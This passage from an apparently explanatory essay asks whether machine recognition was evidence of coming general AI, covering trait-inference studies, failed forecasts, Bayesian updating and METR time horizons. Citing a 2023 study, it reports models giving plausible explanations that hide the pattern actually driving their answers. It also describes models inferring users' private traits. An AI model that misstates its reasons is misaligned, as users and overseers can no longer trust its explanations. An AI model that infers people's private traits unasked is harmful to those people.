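| Location | 56% | 57% |
| Sex | 100% | 100% |
| Relationship status | 30% | 21% |
| Education | 35% | 17% |
| Income | 0% | 0% |

Some of these traits were hardly hidden. In a larger test of six models, the average score for sex was 19% from text alone and 93% with pictures added, presumably because many pictures showed the user. The students also had a disadvantage, since AI models had written the posts and chosen the clues, and other AI models graded the answers. A model may be better than a person at spotting the kind of clue another model would include. Real people leave clues by accident and often leave misleading ones.

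*IP-Dialog* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both general models and a model trained for the task. The models were given conversations that hinted at traits such as age or health, then asked for help that depended on those traits. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than people. Training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on more than 10,000 examples raised its average score from 38% to 55%, above Claude's 50%.

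They then repeated the training without any yes-or-no questions. On tasks that needed a yes or a no, the new version scored 37% at predicting what a user would do and 9% at advising on a decision. Guessing would have given 50%, and the same model had scored 57% and 61% before any special training. Apparently, it had been trained so heavily on other kinds of answer that it often failed to give a yes or a no at all. A version trained on some yes-or-no questions, but none about decisions, scored 80% on decisions. The version trained without yes-or-no questions did better than the leading models on a familiar kind of question, so someone who saw only the 55% would have taken it for the most capable system in the study.

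Models can also attribute traits to things that don't have them. In *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) asked three small models whether each of 8,000 pictures revealed any of 67 kinds of private information. The models did fairly well on most kinds without special training. The researchers then checked 50 pictures that all three models, but not a human annotator, had labelled as revealing someone's gender. The models were right about only 18% of them. Most of the rest showed statues, drawings or dolls. The mistake is understandable, because the question referred to "any subject in the image" without saying that the subject had to be alive. A person might also say that a statue of Venus shows a woman, but would know why that reveals nobody's private information.

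All these tests used models that are now old or small, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of the best models of late 2026. But they show that by 2025 a general-purpose model could match or beat people at inferring some traits, using abilities it had gained from training for other purposes.

### The president's toe

In 2012, a few weeks after the Toronto network won its contest, Andrej Karpathy wrote a blog post about how far computer vision still had to go. Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, chose a photograph in which a man in a suit stands on a scale while Barack Obama, behind him, presses a toe on it. Other people look on and laugh. Someone who gets the joke has to know or work out a good deal:

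- Some of the people in the picture are reflections in mirrors.
- The small pale object under the man is a scale. It is hard to make out, but his posture makes it obvious.
- A scale measures force, so Obama's toe will make the reading too high.
- The man is looking down at the reading and can't see what is happening behind him.
- People care about their weight, so the number is about to surprise him and perhaps embarrass him.
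- The onlookers can see the toe, know that he can't, and are laughing at what he is about to think.
- Presidents don't usually play this sort of prank, which makes it funnier.

The 2012 network might have labelled the scale or a suit. Karpathy thought that a machine able to understand the whole scene was a very long way off, and suspected that it would need a body and years of experience in the world. Current general-purpose models, which have no bodies, explain the joke correctly.

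Explaining the toe on the scale is much better evidence of generality than matching two photographs of Obama's face, because it combines knowledge of optics, mechanics, manners and other people's beliefs, and nobody trained a system specifically to do it. It is also close to what people mean when they say a feed understands them, since it requires working out what somebody knows and how they are likely to feel.

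But this photograph is no longer a good test, because both it and Karpathy's explanation of it are famous. If a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data may include many copies of the explanation, and the model could repeat it as soon as it recognised the picture. The test was sound in 2012 because no system had been trained on the answer.

Unseen pictures are a fairer test, particularly in pairs that differ in one detail. One photograph of a new prank could show a colleague's toe on the scale, and the other could show the toe on the floor or the victim watching the culprit in a mirror. A model that works out the scene should detect that the second picture no longer contains the joke, while one that relies on a familiar explanation will repeat that explanation anyway.

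Experiments with altered pictures show that this is a real danger. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues found that leading models could count the legs of an ordinary dog or the stripes on a well-known logo. When the researchers added a leg or a stripe, the models usually gave the normal number. Across all the altered pictures, they were right only about 17% of the time. Newer models may well do better.

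Some parts of understanding Karpathy's joke may also be harder for a machine than others. GPT-5 did far better on theory of mind than on visual reasoning in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues. A model like this might fail to see the toe in the picture, yet explain perfectly why the prank is funny once someone has told it where the toe is. Researchers could separate these abilities by testing each model twice, once with the picture and once with an accurate description of it.

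### Reasons and correlations

Suppose two systems conclude that a user lives in Melbourne. One is a recommender that groups the user with people who watch videos about Melbourne's football clubs. The other is a language model that reads the user's complaint about the hook turn and explains why it suggests Melbourne. Their answers are equally accurate, but the language model's answer is better evidence of generality.

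One reason is that the model used a fact about traffic that it presumably hadn't learned in order to find out where people live. It can use the same fact to plan a driving lesson or correct a crime novel. The recommender's numbers are useful mainly for predicting what people will watch. Another reason is that the language model can take account of new information. If the user adds that they were only in the city for a month to look after a cousin, the model should withdraw its guess. The recommender can't do this unless looking after the cousin changes what the user watches.

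People's attempts to hide personal traits in text give some evidence that language models respond to meaning. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 Americans read short texts and judged which facts a language model could infer from them, doing only slightly better than chance. The researchers then told them which trait the text revealed and asked them to rewrite it. Their rewrites prevented the inference only 28% of the time. Rewording was the most common approach and the least successful, while making the text vaguer worked better. If the model had relied on particular words, rewording should have worked better than it did.

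However, the texts came from an atypical collection of artificial comments, made to contain traits that language models can reliably infer. The texts therefore favored the models that the people in the study were trying to defeat.

A model's stated reasons also may not be what produced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a few worked multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when A was wrong, and gave plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. A model could similarly guess someone's sex from a stereotype and then cite a more acceptable clue.

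People also give unreliable explanations of their own choices. In an experiment in the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all denied that its position could have mattered. An unreliable explanation therefore doesn't prove that there was no reasoning, because most people would fail that test too.

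Written reasoning seems to contribute to the answer in some cases. Peng and colleagues tried five ways of asking models to use hidden traits. The most effective was to have the model decide which kinds of trait were relevant, infer those traits, and then reply. If the written steps had not affected the reply, their order should have made little difference.

It is safer to judge a system by how its answers change when the evidence changes than by how convincing its explanations are. Even the hook turn is a fairly easy case, because the phrase appears near "Melbourne" so often that a model could connect the two without understanding driving. A harder case would be a writer who complains about hook turns but also mentions a hired car and a long flight home. The strongest association is still with Melbourne, but the writer is probably a visitor.

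## How forecasts from perception fared and how much the evidence weighs

Since at least 1958, people have predicted general AI based on machines that can see, so we can check how their predictions turned out. Events have also tested many of the sceptics' predictions. But a forecast can come true by luck, so we can't judge from the record alone how strong the evidence from recognition is. We also need to ask how likely machines were to master recognition if general AI had still been far away.

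### The perceptron and the summer project

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed. Mitchell quotes the New York Times, which reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". The newspaper said a version that could read and write would be ready in about a year. Popular Science's *From the archives* quotes a similar claim by Rosenblatt, that it would be possible to build conscious brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line.

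The perceptron itself did something much more modest. Rosenblatt (1958) explained how it could learn to tell squares from circles. Light sensors connect at random to two sets of units, one for each answer, and the machine gives the answer whose set has the stronger total signal. Whenever it gives an answer, or the experimenter forces one, the active units in that answer's set grow stronger, so similar pictures become more likely to get the same answer. Rosenblatt calculated that a machine with 100 units in each set, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly classify about 92% of the shapes it had seen and 85% of new ones. He also acknowledged that without a trainer this version ended up giving the same answer to everything.

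The one-year forecast failed. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that machines like the perceptron could solve only a very limited range of problems, and by the mid-1970s governments had sharply cut AI funding. Machines can now talk, see and write, and some robots can walk, but this took more than half a century. Today's general-purpose models are also neural networks, so anyone who saw the perceptron as the start of a promising method was right. But no one could have predicted from its success with squares and circles how long the other abilities would take.

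Papert had made his own mistake about vision in 1966, when he planned the Summer Vision Project at MIT. Students were to build "a significant part of a visual system" in about two months. They would first separate objects from their background and then name them, starting with balls and bricks and moving on to tools and cups. Programs did not become good at naming everyday objects in ordinary photographs until the 2010s. The plan contained no forecast about general AI, but it shows how badly experts could misjudge the difficulty of vision. Some computer scientists later made the opposite mistake and called vision AI-complete. Both judgements were based on how hard the problem seemed at the time.

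Forecasts unrelated to perception did no better in those years. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Claude Shannon, who in 1961 expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years.

### Zuckerberg's ten years

In November 2015, Mark Zuckerberg set a goal for Facebook's systems to be better than people at "all of the primary human senses: vision, hearing, language, general cognition" within five to ten years, according to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you at hearing* (2015). That put the deadline between November 2020 and November 2025.

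Zuckerberg soon dropped general cognition, which is not a sense, from his forecast. In April 2016, according to BigDATAwire (2016), he thought computers could be better than people at seeing, hearing and language within five to ten years. CIO's *Zuckerberg sees 'better than human' AI in next 10 years* quotes his warning that this didn't mean computers would be "thinking or be generally better". Someone who heard only the first version might have expected general intelligence to arrive along with better computer vision.

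| Target | How machines compared with people by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Vision | Better at labelling photographs and searching portraits, worse at unusual poses, altered pictures and many visual puzzles |
| Hearing | About equal to professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls since 2016 or 2017, less reliable in noisy places |
| Language | Better at many translation, reading and writing tasks, though still prone to inventing facts |
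| General cognition | GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues |

Whether the forecast for vision came true depends on the test. By the ImageNet contest's scoring, machines had reached the target several months before Zuckerberg announced it, yet ten years later they still misread pictures in ways no child would. Computing's *Facebook CEO Zuckerberg touts artificial intelligence and virtual reality* quotes a more specific hope of his, that within ten years computers could tell blind people what was in an image. This came true in 2023, when Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, began offering such descriptions with GPT-4.

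General AI had not arrived by November 2025, but by OpenAI's account Zuckerberg missed by less than a year. Franzen (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "Welcome to the AGI era" when the company released its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of such work, so it is unclear whether the model meets that definition. Even so, anyone who took Zuckerberg's first target literally in 2015 was closer than most experts.

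### How the sceptics did

Zuckerberg's researchers were more cautious. In December 2016, LeCun and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela wrote that AI was a long way from being as intelligent as people, or even rats. This was a fair description of the systems of 2016, none of which could do nearly as many things as a rat. It is harder to score as a forecast, because they gave no date for AI catching up. It also suggests that machines would match rats before people, but language models learned to prove theorems without acquiring a rat's ability to find food in a strange building.

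Jerome Pesenti, who ran Facebook's AI division, made a claim that is easier to check when he told Wired in December 2019 that the field would soon hit a wall because the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every year. He said an experiment might cost millions of dollars, but nobody could afford one that cost hundreds of millions or billions. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

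In May 2020 Pesenti also wrote on Twitter that there was no such thing as AGI and that "we are nowhere near matching human intelligence". OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 later that month. Pesenti was right about the AI systems of the time, since GPT-3 could rarely finish even a software task that takes a person one minute. But anyone who took the remark to mean that general AI was many decades away would have been badly prepared for the next six years of AI progress.

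Mitchell's 2021 paper also has a mixed record. She was right that carmakers and journalists had been far too optimistic about self-driving cars, which depend heavily on recognising what is on the road. Business Insider had predicted 10 million of them by 2020. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but in fleets of thousands. Mitchell also listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than people expected, but ChatGPT appeared about a year and a half later. She thought the field's cycle of booms and "AI winters" would probably continue, but there has been no new winter so far.

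These sceptics described existing systems well but were less good at judging how quickly they would improve. More recent forecasters have also misjudged the pace. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, expected much slower progress than occurred, as did the general public. AI experts also underestimated the pace, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic: what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

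The progress that surprised these forecasters was mostly in language models' ability to write software, do mathematics and work as agents, so it doesn't support the argument from recognition.

### When researchers changed their minds

If AI researchers had seen human-level recognition as a sign of general AI, they should have shortened their forecasts in the mid-2010s. Surveys have asked them when there will be an even chance of *high-level machine intelligence*. AI Impacts, which ran the more recent surveys, defines this as unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

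| Survey | Median year for a 50% chance | Main events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | |
| 2016 | 2061 | DeepFace; machines pass the human score on ImageNet |
| 2022 | 2060 | GPT-3; nearly perfect searches of portraits |
| 2023 | 2047 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |

The first survey used a looser definition and a different mix of experts, so the later date in 2016 doesn't show that anyone became more pessimistic. But there is no sign that success with faces and objects made researchers expect general AI sooner. The last two surveys used the same question a little over a year apart, and the median date became 13 years earlier. The surveys can't prove that language models caused the change, though nothing else in AI that year attracted nearly as much attention.

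Surveys are better at showing how researchers' expectations change than at predicting a date. In 2023, some researchers were instead asked almost the same question: when would machines be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people? Their median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for the other question. It had also moved earlier, from 2164 the year before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that optimists may be more likely to work in the field and answer surveys, and that no expert has a track record of predicting general AI.

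A newer panel gives a similar date for a less demanding milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines it as AI that can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical jobs. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' midpoint estimate for the date is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047.

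### How far recognition should change a belief

Researchers could have been wrong to ignore recognition. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what they would have had to assume. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence:

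likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if general AI is near ÷ chance of the evidence if it is far

Suppose that in 2015 someone thought there was a 20% chance of general AI within 15 years, which we can call "near". The old odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. They then learn that machines match people at recognising faces and objects. They think this was 95% likely if general AI is near, and 80% likely if it is far:

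likelihood ratio = 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19

new odds = 0.25 × 1.19 = 0.30

new probability = 0.30 ÷ 1.30 = 23%

Someone else also starts at 20%, but thinks that machines would have only a 10% chance of matching people at recognition if general AI were far away:

likelihood ratio = 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5

new odds = 0.25 × 9.5 = 2.4

new probability = 2.4 ÷ 3.4 = 70%

We can check this by imagining 1,000 possible worlds, with general AI near in 200 and far in 800. Machines master recognition in 190 of the 200 worlds where general AI is near. Of the 800 where it is far, they master recognition in 640 according to the first person and in 80 according to the second. So among the worlds where machines master recognition, general AI is near in 190 of 830 on the first person's estimate and in 190 of 270 on the second's.

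These two people agree about what machines can do and how likely general AI was to begin with, but disagree about one thing, which is how easily machines could have mastered recognition without general AI. Disputes about newer systems can be similar. In a review of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI notes that people can agree about how AI will score on benchmarks and still disagree about when general AI will arrive, because they give those scores different weight.

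Most of the evidence about recognition favours 80% over 10%. Programs read handwritten addresses decades before anyone had built a general-purpose model. DeepFace and its successors compared faces about as well as people do but could do nothing else. Bees and archerfish can learn to pick out a human face, and people's memory for faces is only weakly related to their general intelligence. Classifiers can also score well by relying on make-up, brightness or the grass behind a cow, so a test may require less ability than its name suggests.

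There is some evidence for a lower number. People who are good at recognising unfamiliar objects tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and the systems that learned to recognise objects in odd positions were mostly large and broadly trained. Understanding a whole scene, such as a prank with a bathroom scale, takes more general knowledge still. Inferring hidden traits from Likes or viewing habits takes less, since decades-old statistics can do it wherever there are enough records. It makes sense to give each of these achievements its own ratio:

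| What machines can do | Chance if near | Chance if far | Ratio | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer traits from millions of users' records | 95% | 95% | 1.0 | 20% |
| Match people at recognising faces and objects | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Explain unfamiliar scenes as well as people do | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 44% |

These percentages are judgements, and a reader may prefer others. But to go from 20% to 70% because of a video feed, someone would have to believe that feeds like TikTok's would probably not work if general AI were far away, and the Likes study makes that very hard to believe.

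Three independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would raise the belief from 20% to about 30%. The successes at matching faces, labelling photographs and guessing sexual orientation from dating pictures should raise it less, because they all came from the same kind of network. Anyone who knew that the network worked on one of these tasks should have expected it to work on the others, so the second and third successes add little.

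Failure to master recognition would have been much more informative than success. On the first person's numbers, machines fail in 5% of worlds where general AI is near and 20% of those where it is far. The ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25, so failure would lower the belief that general AI is near from 20% to about 6%. This assumes that a general AI would very probably be able to see. GPT-4 was fairly general even though Hendrycks and colleagues treated it as blind, so 5% may be too low.

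### A true forecast with a weak argument

If OpenAI is right about GPT-6 Astra, someone who looked at DeepFace in 2014 and concluded that general AI was about ten years away made a very accurate forecast. That doesn't show that their reasoning was good, just as a woman may expect to pass an exam because she is wearing her lucky scarf, and then pass because she studied.

Someone could have argued that general AI was near because machines could do something that takes human insight when they mastered chess in 1997 or learned to read handwriting at the post office. General AI did not arrive within 15 years of either. The argument would have produced at least two false predictions before any correct one, and there have been too few such milestones to estimate its accuracy more precisely.

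Another test is whether a forecast came true for the reason given. General-purpose models did use the deep networks that had won at image recognition, so those who argued from the method were partly right about the cause. But those models also needed transformers, huge amounts of text and reinforcement learning, none of which follows from a high score on tests with faces. Mitchell quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who forecast in 2008 that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Legg based this largely on the growth of computing power, which did turn out to be one of the main things that made language models better. That was a better reason for his date than face recognition could have been, though more computing power didn't guarantee that anyone would find a method able to use it.

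The same caution applies to people who were wrong. Pesenti expected progress to stall because of cost, a sensible reason even though companies proved willing to pay. The first-step fallacy is still a fallacy no matter when general AI arrives.

### Better indicators

A good indicator would be something machines are unlikely to achieve while general AI is far away. Performance on unfamiliar tasks is a better candidate than recognition, because developers can't simply collect millions of examples of the right answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test. EconoTimes reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded 62.7% with its standard software for connecting models to the puzzles, and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's system.

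Either score is far better evidence of generality than a perfect score on faces would be. The gap between them shows that the surrounding software matters too, so the more relevant score for judging how well Astra copes with unfamiliar work is the one from the setup more like that work. Developers have also known about this style of puzzle for years, so it is more familiar than it once was.

The length of the tasks that a system can complete is another good indicator. People recognize things at a glance, and Ng's one-second rule covers little beyond that. In longer tasks, mistakes accumulate. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its errors, has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To finish a day's work, it has to find and correct its mistakes and change its plan when something unexpected happens.

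METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures this with the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. An AI model then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve that falls as the tasks get longer, which we can write like this:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

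Here t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply the curve falls, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, the model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, and the model itself usually takes much less.

A METR team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) found that the best models of early 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra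 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This progress surprised people who follow it professionally. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, when one model was already at about 12 hours, she thought that much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

METR's time horizons are less exact than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three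 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Doing well on these tasks also doesn't guarantee success at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI tests for METR, whose staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, however, and according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

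Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam used data from inside two companies to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. It was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while estimates based on METR's tasks were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks were impossible to begin with, which may explain part of the difference. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work.

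Others think general AI is very close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. They changed their forecast after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Naam and Lifland's team disagree about how much useful research AI can already do. They could settle this with better records from inside the companies.
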